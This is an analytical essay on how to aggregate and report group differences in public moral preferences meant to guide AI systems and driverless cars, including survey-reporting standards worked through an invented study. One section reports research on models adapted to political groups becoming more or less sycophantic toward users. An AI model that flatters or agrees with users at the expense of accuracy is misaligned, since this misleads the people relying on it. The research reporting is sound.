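The philosopher John Harris rejects the use of such surveys to decide who lives. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, quote him calling the Moral Machine work "useless" and the idea of settling the matter by sampling preferences "outrageous in the extreme". If he is right, a perfectly representative sample would be no better than a biased one, because a count of preferences is the wrong kind of evidence.

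The Moral Machine's creators do not want engineers to code the public's preferences into cars either. They argue in Behavioral Scientist that experts are free to reject the public's view but should know what it is. For example, a German expert commission ruled out any discrimination by age, while Moral Machine visitors largely approved of sparing children over the elderly. Policymakers who side with the commission will have to explain that choice to people who disagree.

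The team also suggests using public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts cannot agree. The same commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, so a car that can save five people by hitting one cannot follow both rules. A tiebreaker gives the public influence, so it matters who answers the surveys. The team says governments would need to survey representative samples of their own citizens.

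Savulescu and colleagues partly agree with Harris. They think some preferences, such as a preference for saving members of one's own ethnic group, should have no influence however many people hold them. They also object to adopting whichever preferences are strongest, because the ranking varies by region. Respondents in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, for example, cared more about sparing the law-abiding than about sparing the young.

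But they argue that ignoring the public and relying on moral theory does not work either, because the theories conflict. Utilitarians would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but some deontologists would not. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance. The theories also rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions, which the wording of a question can sway too. Relying on theory alone could let a few unusual people, rather than the majority, impose their views on everyone else.

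Their alternative is *collective reflective equilibrium*, in which policymakers look for a position that fits public attitudes, people's behaviour and ethical principles together, revising each in light of the others. Public attitudes count for more where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. An earlier article, *From public preferences to ethical policy* (Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell, 2019), was stricter, allowing preferences to count only after screening for bias and only to the degree that they match major ethical theories.

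This answers Harris well when the choice is between defensible options. It helps less when people dispute which options are defensible, as they do about abortion. In those cases, whoever screens the options has more influence than any respondent.

### When disagreement should lower confidence

If moral judgements are evidence of what is right, a disagreement between groups should sometimes make a developer less sure. Suppose that two answers to a moral question seem equally plausible beforehand, and that conservatives and liberals each reach the right one 70% of the time, independently of each other. If both groups give the same answer, the probability that it is right is

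0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.84

If the two groups give opposite answers, each answer has a 0.50 probability of being right, so the survey gives no reason to prefer either. But if one group would have given the same answer regardless of the truth, its answer is not evidence, and confidence in the other group's answer stays at 0.70.

The numbers are made up, since nobody knows how often a group is right about morality, but the calculation does not depend on the groups' shares of the sample. If both groups took their view from the same source, their agreement justifies less confidence than 0.84. Two groups that favour the same option with different strength agree about which option is better, so their difference should lower confidence only in how much weight the preference deserves.

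A developer who wants to discount one group's answer needs a reason other than disliking it, such as the group's self-interest. For example, liberals and conservatives in the experiments each judged harm to their own side more severely, so this reason applies to both groups.

Another reason is that people might disown the preference themselves. Moral Machine visitors favoured high-status characters in their choices, but when they could set a slider for status, the most common position was equal treatment. Awad and colleagues read this as an implicit bias that respondents would probably be unhappy to see a car act on. Some visitors may have set the slider to the answer that looked better, but a principle people will state openly still seems a better basis for policy than a tendency they would deny.

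Ignorance explains a disagreement if better information would remove it. In a 2022 survey, later presented as *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 US online workers whether new facts would change their moral views. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. People are poor at predicting their own reactions, and a different fact may have changed their minds. Still, the answers suggest that much of the disagreement about abortion is not about facts, and that a developer cannot expect to resolve it by giving people better information.

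### Averaging the groups

The simplest response to a remaining disagreement is to average people's preferences. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed doing this with the Moral Machine data. Their method estimates how much weight each visitor gives to every feature, such as youth or legality, and averages these weights over all visitors. The car then scores each of two outcomes by multiplying its features by the average weights and adding the results, and chooses the outcome with the higher score.

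Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed what this does to a minority. In their model, the population consists of two groups whose members all think alike. Each group's weights form an arrow of length one, and the angle between the two arrows measures how much they disagree. If the possible outcomes vary equally in every direction, then

share of choices on which the groups disagree = angle between the arrows / 180°

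The average is an arrow somewhere between the two, closer to the majority's. Among the choices on which the groups disagree,

share that the minority wins = angle from the majority to the average / angle from the majority to the minority

Suppose 70% of people care only about age and 30% care only about legality. The two groups' arrows are at right angles, so the groups disagree on half of all choices. The average gives age a weight of 0.7 and legality 0.3, which puts it 23° from the majority's arrow. The minority therefore wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputes, which is less than its 30% share of the population. The table applies the formula to other cases.

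| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes won by a 10% minority | By a 30% minority | By a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

The more a minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of disputes it wins. Under-recruiting the minority reduces that share further. When the two groups' views are 120° apart, a group that makes up 30% of the population but only 20% of the sample wins 12% of disputes instead of 21%. Losing a third of its respondents therefore reduces its wins by almost half. To win 30% of disputes, in line with its share of the population, it would have to make up about 37% of the sample.

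The minority can do even worse when features are simply present or absent. In a choice between a young jaywalker and an old person crossing legally, the average weights always favour the young jaywalker, by 0.7 to 0.3. The people who care about legality get their way only when age makes no difference. Averaging is still milder than a separate majority vote on every choice, which would give the minority no wins at all in Feffer and colleagues' model.

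Averaging also gives groups a reason to exaggerate. When the two groups' views are 60° apart, a 30% minority that answers honestly wins 28% of disputes. If it pretends its view is 115° from the majority's, it can pull the average further and win 42%. But the majority is larger, so it can always cancel the minority's pull exactly by exaggerating in the opposite direction. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. No stable outcome exists if the groups are nearly equal in size and strongly opposed. For a 49% minority, this happens once the groups' views are about 106° apart.

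According to Feffer and colleagues, people can exaggerate strategically without conspiring if they know how large each group is and where the average lies. Paid survey respondents rarely know either, so exaggeration is probably a minor problem in most existing datasets. It would be more serious in a public consultation that published running totals and promised to act on them. The −10 to +10 ratings in the CoVal dataset would be easy to exploit, because someone whose true rating of a criterion is +4 can enter +10 and count two and a half times as much.

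Other ways of combining answers remove the incentive to exaggerate but have drawbacks. In the two-group model, taking the median of each weight adopts the majority's weights and ignores the minority's, even when everyone answers honestly. Choosing one person at random and adopting their weights gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of deciding. Each group's chance is proportional to its size, but the result still reflects only one group, which is hard to defend for a rule that governs every car on the road.

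Developers can also favour some people deliberately when they decide whose answers to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who can afford human answers to only some questions and uses an AI model to predict the rest. Spending the budget wherever it most improves average accuracy can leave one group badly represented, even if another way of spending it would have met every group's minimum. For example, if each answer from group A removes twice as much error as one from group B, the whole budget may go to group A. They prove that if all the minimums can be met together, some set of group weights leads to an allocation that meets them. Someone still has to choose the minimums on moral grounds.

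### Acting only on what groups share

A developer can avoid trading one group's wishes against another's by using only principles that both accept. Huang and colleagues did this for their public constitution by multiplying the two opinion groups' rates of agreement with each statement and ranking the statements by the result. Software identified the groups by mapping voters so that people who had voted alike were close together, then dividing them into two clusters.

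The method differs most from an ordinary vote when one group is large. If 80% of voters belong to group A, and 95% of group A but only 40% of group B accept a statement, overall support is 84% but the score is 0.38. The cut-off of 0.723 is strict. If both groups accept a statement at the same rate, that rate must be at least 85%, so a statement that 80% of each group accept would score 0.64 and fail.

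Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers worked down their ranking until the public version had the same number. The cut-off of 0.723 resulted from that target, not from a judgement about the right amount of agreement. A constitution half as long would have had a higher cut-off.

The score protects only groups that the software identifies as clusters. Suppose a religious minority makes up a tenth of one of two clusters and unanimously rejects a statement that 95% of everyone else accepts. Agreement in that cluster is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Multiplying by the other cluster's agreement gives a score of 0.855 × 0.95 = 0.81, and the statement passes. Recruiting more members of the minority might have given it its own cluster, and therefore a veto.

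The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. This is good evidence that shared principles can produce a usable model, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether its behaviour matches what the public wanted.

A larger difficulty is that shared principles don't settle every question. Both groups may accept that a chatbot should be honest and respectful, yet disagree about how it should answer a user who asks whether abortion is wrong. If the constitution leaves the subject out, other parts of the training will determine the answer.

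Developers who keep only compatible wishes can lose some of what participants wanted, as happened in CoVal. Hitzig and colleagues released the data in two versions. The full version has an average of 15.4 criteria for each of 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict. The core version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility. In one prompt, a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to avoid religious commentary, and others wanted it to include relevant Islamic context. The core version includes a criterion for a neutral tone but none that mentions Islam.

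Unlike the two-cluster score, an average rating lets a large group outvote a small one, and Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. In their validation study, they asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts, and compared the crowd's combined ranking with the order that each version predicted. The full version got 75% of the pairs right and the core version 76%. Because a crowd's combined ranking mostly reflects its majority, this test can show that the core version kept the majority's wishes, but it would not reveal much harm to people outside the majority.

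### What changed in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI also looked for common ground in a survey on its Model Spec, in which about a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants agreed especially often with the AI model applying the Spec when the topic was honesty, fairness or objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

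The overall agreement of about 80% can hide a group that the Spec serves badly. If a tenth of participants agreed with the model half the time, the average would be the same as long as the rest agreed 83% of the time.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so the disagreements that led to changes were between participants and the Spec, not between groups of participants. Some proposed changes clarified the wording where it had left open something that people wanted and the existing principles already supported. Others would have changed a principle, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules.

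OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the proposals against considerations that participants had not seen. Someone ranking four replies to a political question has no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign used the same permission to send millions of tailored messages. Participants who ranked sexual content also did not have to weigh it against children's safety. These are legitimate reasons to overrule a survey, especially if it serves as advice. They also mean that OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

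The company calls disagreement among participants a subject for future research and says that no single default will satisfy everyone. It suggests that later work could define several defaults for people with different values.

### Separate models and settings

Training a separate model for each group avoids the need for a compromise, and researchers have already done this with the ratings of liberals, conservatives and other groups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training has side effects. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

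The team adapted four open models to 13 US groups, including Democrats, Republicans, men, women and people with low, middle or high incomes. The training data came from 1,065 opinion-poll questions. For each question, they trained the model to prefer a reply arguing for the group's most common answer over one arguing for a different answer. They compared this method with training on the preferred replies alone and with simply describing the group in the prompt.

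They then tested each model on subjects outside its training. In one test, 200 people described a personal conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and another model rated how warmly each reply affirmed the writer. In other tests, the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged the model's answer. They removed posts that revealed the writer's group, so the models could not adapt to who was asking.

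Models adapted to Democrats affirmed the writers more than the original models did, and models adapted to Republicans affirmed them less. The Republican decrease appeared in all four base models and the Democratic increase in three. But the models adapted to Democrats abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. Adapting a model to a group can therefore make it more sycophantic in one respect and less in another. On four of the seven measures, including how much accuracy a model lost when the user suggested something false, the shifts differed between groups no more than chance would explain.

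A single sycophancy score would miss much of this because the changes cancel out. With the main training method, 9 of the 52 models would have looked unchanged on average, even though each had shifted by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

"Sycophancy" may also be the wrong name for some of the change. A model may side with a writer because it has learned one party's views on family duties, not to please the writer. Zhao and colleagues found that the Democratic models were both more critical of some writers and warmer in affirming them than the Republican models were, which simple flattery would not produce. The team trained each model only once, and all four base models were small (at most 8 billion parameters). As with Ali and colleagues' models, training on random halves of the respondents would be a useful control.

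Adapting models to particular groups had modest and uneven benefits. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, models picked their group's answer 41% of the time, up from 29% before adaptation. A "Republican" model would still usually give an answer other than the most common Republican one. Agreement rose for every group, but it started higher for Democrats and rose more, which roughly doubled the gap between the parties.

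A model trained on a group's answers can also serve some members of that group badly. Zhao and colleagues trained only on the most common answer to each question, so a view held by 45% of Republicans could be left out of training. They also counted independents who leaned towards a party as members of that party, and excluded people who leaned towards neither. People in the same demographic group often have opposite preferences, so letting each user choose a setting may serve them better than assigning a model by politics or gender.

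Letting each user choose an AI's settings works only when the user bears most of the consequences. Savulescu and colleagues reject this approach for driverless cars, citing earlier research in which 76% of participants said cars should save the most lives. On a scale up to 100, participants rated their likelihood of buying a car that protected them and their family at about 50, and one that would sacrifice them at 19. If every owner chose self-protection, pedestrians would face more danger without having had a say. A user can reasonably choose whether a chatbot discusses religion from a secular or a traditional point of view, but it is harder to defend letting a manager use one to avoid hiring women, because that choice harms the women.

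### Letting a procedure decide

People who disagree about abortion might still agree on how to settle policy about it. Huang and colleagues use this idea to defend their method, in which everyone could vote and propose statements on equal terms. People may accept principles they dislike if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested how far such acceptance goes. About 20% of their respondents strongly agreed that abortion in early pregnancy was immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. The researchers then asked whether good social policy comes from each of seven sources: democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, friends and family, long reflection, and debate between well-intentioned experts.

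On average, respondents favoured all seven procedures. Support rose when the question described a future society of wise and well-meaning people, and fell when respondents were asked to imagine the procedure reaching the opposite of their own view. Even when that view was about abortion, average support stayed positive for every procedure except friends and family.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and they lose nothing by accepting a hypothetical defeat. Most respondents also expected each procedure to move society closer to their own opinion, and those who expected this more strongly tended to support the procedure more. The sample was not nationally representative, and the researchers did not record political affiliation, so one side may have been much less willing to accept defeat than the other.

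Supporting seven procedures also does not settle which one to use. Maximising happiness is closer to a moral theory than to a neutral way of resolving disputes, and it could easily lead to a policy that voters would reject. Any procedure that involves people needs a rule about who takes part, because a vote among a chatbot's users and a vote among all citizens could produce different results for the same reason that two survey samples do. A vote or a citizens' debate has the advantage of making the choice of participants a public question about who is entitled to decide, whereas a survey panel's composition often depends on who signed up.

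In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to reduce support for the procedures. Changing the wording of the answers made little difference, but respondents were less supportive when the people deciding had different political or moral views from their own. Trust in a procedure therefore depends partly on who decides, and a group that sees few of its own members on a panel may reject the result even if the panel treated everyone equally.

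Support fell much further when the researchers replaced the wise future humans with benevolent AI systems that were just as intelligent and well informed. A third survey, from 2023, asked another 1,000 Americans which values should guide AI assistants, government advisers and robots that are smarter than humans. *Aligned with who* reports the survey's conclusion that respondents may be open to AI that follows a process for finding better values, and that the current default way of choosing an AI's values would lead to the outcome they liked least. These respondents seem willing to have AI carry out the result of a fair process, but much less willing to let AI run it. OpenAI raises a similar concern about its own survey, in which a reasoning model helped turn people's rankings into proposed rules. It warns that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find those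 parts harder to interpret.

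## How to report and interpret variation between groups

Readers can judge whether a survey's result depends on who took it only if the researchers report who answered, what each group said and how certain each estimate is. Several standards cover parts of this. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) sets out what members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) must disclose about their polls. ICEMAN, a checklist from medicine, helps readers judge claims that a treatment works better in some patients than in others. Psychologists have proposed statements of *constraints on generality*, and machine-learning researchers have written questionnaires for documenting datasets. An invented study shows how to combine these standards and what they leave out.

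A developer wants to know how US adults think a chatbot should respond in three situations. One user asks for a joke mocking a religion, which the chatbot can write or refuse to write. Another asks for a fake job reference, which it can also write or refuse to write. A third wants to tell their dying mother, falsely, that her sons have ended a feud, and the chatbot can help with the lie or advise against it. Researchers put all three questions to 1,200 members of an online panel. Respondents also place themselves on a six-point political scale with no midpoint, where 360 (30%) choose the conservative side and 840 the liberal side.

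### Population and recruitment

The report should name the target population first. A sample that is 30% conservative has too few conservatives to represent all US adults, but it may be about right for the developer's own users.

*Constraints on Generality (COG)*, an article in Perspectives on Psychological Science, proposes that every empirical paper identify its target population and justify treating the sample as representative of it. The proposed statement also covers the materials, the procedure and the period to which the findings apply. For the invented study it might read:

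> We expect these results to hold for English-speaking US adults and for text chatbots. We do not know whether they hold in other countries, or for people who would never join an online panel. We collected the answers in March, and a public row over religious satire could change the answers about the joke.

Other researchers can use a statement like this to decide whom to recruit when repeating the study. But its content depends on what the authors already suspect. The article suggests ending with a sentence that the authors have "no reason to believe" the results depend on anything else, and a team that never asked about politics could write that honestly. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* single out race, social status, nationality and culture as characteristics to discuss, but not politics.

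The report should then describe recruitment and composition, so that readers can see how the sample might differ from the population. AAPOR requires pollsters who release results to state whether they drew a probability sample or used volunteers, how they recruited and paid people, and what quotas they set. They must also give the exact wording of the questions, the survey dates and the variables behind any weights. They must identify any AI-generated answers and may not call the simulated people participants.

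However, the rules do not require pollsters to report the sample's political composition, and pollsters have 30 days after a request to release the number of people behind a subgroup estimate. A report on moral judgements should include both when it is published. It should also include the question used to sort people into groups, because asking people to place themselves politically and asking which party they support can classify the same person differently.

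### Groups and margin

Researchers should choose the groups before they see the answers, or they can keep regrouping people until a difference appears. ICEMAN addresses this risk. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, built it with a panel of experts and tested it on 17 potential users. For a single randomised trial, it asks five questions about a claimed difference between groups:

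1. Did the researchers correctly predict its direction in advance?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a test of the difference itself make chance an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few groupings, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the trait is a scale, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut points?

The accompanying manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, illustrates why predictions matter. An early trial reported that aspirin prevented strokes in men with cerebrovascular disease but not in women. The researchers had not predicted a difference in that direction, and later studies did not find it. In the meantime, many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years.

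In the invented study, the researchers record in advance that they expect conservatives to be more willing to decline the joke and refuse the reference. They make no prediction about the lie. They also decide in advance to divide liberals from conservatives at the middle of the scale, so that they can't later count only "very conservative" people as conservatives if that produces a larger gap. They should still report the average at each of the six points, because a steady trend across the scale is more credible than a jump at one point.

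*Governing Artificial Intelligence* excluded people at the centre of its ideology scale when it compared left and right. This separates the groups clearly, but readers who want to calculate the pooled result for a different political mix also need an estimate for the centre.

The choice of categories needs a justification too. Mickel (2024) argues that a dataset's racial categories, and how its creators assign people to them, affect how well the dataset represents those people. An "Asian" category, for instance, could hide a disagreement between Indian and Chinese Americans.

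The remaining decision is how large a gap must be to matter. The invented team sets this minimum at 0.10 on a scale described below, which corresponds to a difference of five percentage points in the share choosing an option. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a choice experiment, is a recent precedent. It planned an equivalence test and fixed in advance the largest change in an effect that would still count as negligible.

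Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN to assess claims that a difference exists, so it doesn't help to show that a difference is negligible. They also designed it for randomised trials. A conjoint study resembles one because researchers randomise the features of each dilemma and can test whether a feature's effect varies with respondents' politics. The invented study has no randomisation, so ICEMAN's questions are useful there only as a guide.

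### Estimates, gaps and weights

Each preference score in the table is the share choosing the option in brackets minus the share choosing the alternative. If 60% want the chatbot to decline the joke and 40% want it to write the joke, the score is +0.20. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | Conservatives | Liberals | Gap | Pooled, unweighted | Pooled, weighted | Threshold share of conservatives |
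|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke (decline) | +0.20 (+0.10 to +0.30) | −0.16 (−0.23 to −0.09) | 0.36 (0.24 to 0.48) | −0.05 | +0.04 | 44% |
| Reference (refuse) | +0.70 (+0.63 to +0.77) | +0.50 (+0.44 to +0.56) | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.29) | +0.56 | +0.61 | None |
| Lie (help) | −0.04 (−0.14 to +0.06) | +0.05 (−0.02 to +0.12) | −0.09 (−0.21 to +0.03) | +0.02 | 0.00 | Unknown |

Each group has its own estimate so that readers can calculate the result for a different mix of groups. The gap between groups has its own interval because comparing two separate significance tests does not show whether the groups differ. The unweighted column uses the sample's share of conservatives, 30%, and the weighted column uses 55%, which the researchers took from a probability survey that asked the same political question. Showing both columns lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the weighting. The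 threshold share lets readers who doubt the 55% figure see how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

AAPOR allows researchers to publish uncertainty intervals for a volunteer panel only if they describe the model behind the intervals and how they validated its assumptions. Here the model treats the panel's conservatives as a random draw from all conservatives, and its liberals likewise. The researchers cannot check this assumption for the moral questions, but they can ask panelists about religious attendance or past votes and compare the answers with reliable outside figures. If the panel's conservatives go to church much less than conservatives nationally, the intervals understate the real uncertainty.

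### What each result supports

On the joke, the two groups favour opposite options, and both intervals are clear of zero. But the pooled direction is uncertain. At any conservative share between about 29% and 63%, the interval around the pooled estimate includes zero, and both the sample's 30% and the population's 55% fall in that range. The report can say:

> Most conservatives (60%) wanted the chatbot to decline the joke, and most liberals (58%) wanted it to write the joke. The survey does not show which option US adults as a whole prefer.

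Writing "Americans want chatbots to decline jokes about religion" would overstate the result, even though the weighted estimate is positive. The opposite claim, based only on the unweighted figure, would have as little support.

For the fake reference, both groups clearly favour refusal. The whole interval for the gap lies above 0.10, so the difference in strength is large enough to matter by the standard the team set. Yet correcting the political mix changes the pooled estimate by only 0.05. The report can say:

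> Large majorities of conservatives (85%) and liberals (75%) wanted the chatbot to refuse, and the majority was larger among conservatives.

"Conservatives object to fake references and liberals accept them" would turn a difference in size into a reversal.

The result for the lie looks like a reversal too, because the estimates have opposite signs. The formula even gives a threshold share of 56%. But each group's interval includes zero, and so does the pooled interval at every possible mix, so the researchers should not publish the 56%. An equivalence test fails as well, because the 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.19 to +0.01 and extends beyond the 0.10 margin. The report can say:

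> The survey does not show which option either group prefers, or whether the groups differ by enough to matter.

Saying that liberals and conservatives disagree about comforting lies would be an overclaim, and so would saying that they agree. If the true gap is 0.09, a study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The next table covers these patterns and some others that researchers are likely to meet.

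| Result | Permitted conclusion | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' intervals lie on opposite sides of zero | The groups favour opposite options | The population favours one of them, unless the weighted estimate is also clear of zero |
| Both intervals lie on the same side, and the gap's interval lies beyond the margin | The groups favour the same option with different strength | The groups disagree about which option is better |
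| Both intervals lie on the same side, and the gap's 90% interval lies within the margin | The groups favour the same option about equally | Individuals within the groups agree |
| Only one group's interval excludes zero | That group has a known direction | The other group is indifferent |
| The gap is clear of zero, but neither group's estimate is | The groups differ | They favour opposite options |
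| Neither the groups' estimates nor the gap are clear of zero | The direction and the difference are unknown | The groups agree |

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* shows several of these patterns. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the United States preferred regulation by governments to regulation by technology firms. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. The pooled preference for government therefore does not describe Brazilians. Showing that Brazil's preference truly runs in the opposite direction would require a test that corrects for comparing seven countries.

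All seven countries' estimates favoured safety over innovation, but after weighting, those for China and India fell just short of statistical significance. The data support the conclusion that respondents in the other five countries favoured safety, but do not show that Chinese and Indian respondents were indifferent.

### Group averages and stereotypes

In the invented study, 40% of conservatives want the chatbot to write the religious joke. A headline saying that conservatives want chatbots to decline such jokes could lead readers to assume, wrongly, that any given conservative does. If someone picks one conservative and one liberal at random, there is a 48% chance that they give the same answer about the joke, a 35% chance that only the conservative wants the chatbot to decline, as the headline suggests, and a 17% chance that only the liberal does.

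Reports should say how many people in each group held the minority view, alongside the group's average. They should also say "more likely to" when the data show only that an answer was more common in one group than another. Ali and colleagues go further in their discussion section, attributing the differences between their trained models to groups that "differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality". But people who rated the same reply gave different ratings about 85% of the time, and agreement about toxicity was low within every group the study compared. It would be safer to say that men were somewhat less likely than women to call a reply toxic, and that members of both groups often disagreed among themselves.

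The hypothetical team could ask some respondents the same questions again a week later to distinguish settled disagreement from careless answers. If most of the 40% of conservatives who wanted the joke written give the same answer again, they are a real minority within their group rather than people who clicked at random.

Dataset documentation can preserve this information for whoever trains a model on the answers. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for dataset creators about how they selected annotators, whether they analysed patterns of disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the labels they release. The last question matters because a dataset with only majority votes would label the joke "write it" and discard the conservatives' view.

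The list does not include sample sizes within groups, confidence intervals or statistical tests, and it includes demographic statistics only if the creators have them. It also covers which perspectives would be harmful to include and how the creators screened them out. In a hypothetical example, Díaz and colleagues exclude annotators who fail to label certain tweets as toxic. This may be sensible for building a content filter, but researchers who select people by their answers to one moral question can no longer use the sample to measure how much the public disagrees about similar questions. Researchers should report how many people each screen removed and, if possible, from which groups.

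### False findings from many subgroups

The more groups a team compares, the more differences it will find by chance. The ICEMAN manual's best-known example is a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, in which the drug appeared slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra and beneficial to everyone else. That analysis was deliberately provocative, but a survey of moral judgements that splits people by religion, region and income could easily produce an equally meaningless result that has a plausible explanation.

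Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing a few comparisons in advance, and can label the rest exploratory. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* registered five comparisons of respondents' attitudes before data collection, including one between left and right, and labelled a later comparison of elites with other citizens as exploratory.

Another remedy is *partial pooling*, the adjustment that multilevel regression with post-stratification applies to thin cells. Here it would pull each small group's estimate towards the overall average. Suppose the invented team splits the answers about the fake reference by religion. Of 25 members of a small faith, only 10 want the chatbot to refuse, a score of −0.20, compared with +0.56 in the whole sample. The standard error for so few people is about 0.20. If the true scores of religious groups typically differ from the average by 0.10, then

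weight on the group's own answers = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.2

adjusted estimate = 0.2 × (−0.20) + 0.8 × 0.56 = +0.41

Adjusting for many comparisons can make an apparent reversal between groups disappear, whether it was a fluke or a real disagreement. The ICEMAN manual warns that every method of making this adjustment makes real differences harder to detect. Reports should therefore show the raw estimate and the number of respondents next to the adjusted estimate.

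The result also depends on the figure of 0.10 for how much groups differ. A model can estimate this figure roughly from data on eight or ten religious groups, but data on only liberals and conservatives provide almost no information about it, so the analyst's assumption largely determines how far the model pulls the two groups' estimates together. The blog post *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences* argues that researchers should think in terms of a multilevel model, the kind used for partial pooling, even when they have data from only one experiment. This is good advice for deciding how cautious to be, but a single experiment cannot show how much the results would vary between experiments.

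When a claimed difference between subgroups has low credibility, the ICEMAN manual advises using the overall estimate for every subgroup. This makes sense for a drug, since patients probably respond similarly unless there is reason to think otherwise. The approach needs more care in a survey of moral views, where the overall estimate mostly reflects the largest group. Applying it to a small faith would mean assuming that its members agree with the majority. If the purpose is to represent them, it is better to report that their view is unknown and to recruit more of them.

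Replication tests whether a difference arose by chance. If two groups do not differ, one study has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a significant gap, but two independent studies have only about a 1 in 800 chance of both finding one in the same direction. The ICEMAN manual describes a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries in which researchers examined more than 20 patient characteristics. The operation seemed less beneficial for patients taking low-dose aspirin, but a later trial that randomly assigned aspirin doses found the opposite.

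Such checks are rare. Schandelmaier and colleagues cite an analysis which found that researchers hardly ever try to replicate subgroup differences from trials. A failed replication is also ambiguous, because the new study may have had only an even chance of detecting a real gap. A successful replication may repeat an error in the first study. If the invented team surveys the same panel again with the same questions, it will reproduce any bias in who joins the panel and any effect of the wording. A second panel and a reworded joke question would make a better test, but if the gap then disappeared, the team would not know whether the panel or the wording was responsible.

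### Small groups and privacy

Detailed reporting can make respondents identifiable. Suppose the invented team releases individual answers labelled by six age bands, two sexes, five education levels, two political groups and eight religions. There are 960 possible combinations for 1,200 people, so many respondents would have a combination that nobody else in the sample shared. Someone who knew that a neighbour had taken part might be able to find that neighbour's answers.

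Before members release data, AAPOR requires them to consider how someone could use readily available AI tools to identify people in it. Díaz and colleagues also urge extra care with published demographics. But AAPOR expects members to make datasets available for checking, with identifying variables removed. If the team removes religion to protect respondents, outsiders cannot test whether religion explains the political gap. A reasonable compromise is to publish tables for large groups and let approved researchers analyse the full data under a confidentiality agreement.

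Small groups are also easy to misrepresent. With 25 respondents, the margin of error on the preference score is about 0.39, so the data would barely support a headline about that faith. Combining it with several others under "other religions" would give a more precise estimate, but one that might not describe any of them. It is better to *oversample*, which means recruiting extra members of the group and then weighting them down in the pooled estimate. With 400 members, the margin would fall to about 0.10. Oversampling costs money, though, and a panel may not have 400 members of a small faith. In that case, the report should list the group with its sample size and a note that there were too few respondents for an estimate.

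### Politics as a cause

A gap between liberals and conservatives does not show that ideology caused their judgements. In ICEMAN's terms, a trait that predicts where an effect is larger need not be the reason that it is larger. Suppose that people who attend religious services every week score +0.40 for declining the joke and everyone else scores −0.30, whatever their politics. If 71% of conservatives and 20% of liberals attend weekly, the group estimates are

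conservatives: 0.71 × 0.40 − 0.29 × 0.30 = +0.20

liberals: 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.30 = −0.16

In the invented study, politics makes no difference to the scores of people who attend religious services equally often. The researchers can check for this by comparing liberals and conservatives with the same attendance. If attendance matters, they should weight on it as well as on politics. Ali and colleagues did not adjust their political comparison for religion, so religion could account for some of the gap they found.

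Adjustment is not always appropriate. A developer who wants to know how many conservatives will dislike a rule needs the unadjusted figure, because they will dislike it whether the reason is their politics or their religion. The adjusted figure is more useful to someone studying why people disagree, but even a gap that remains after every adjustment doesn't show whether people's politics or their moral views came first. Some people adopt their party's moral views, and others choose a party because of the views they already hold.
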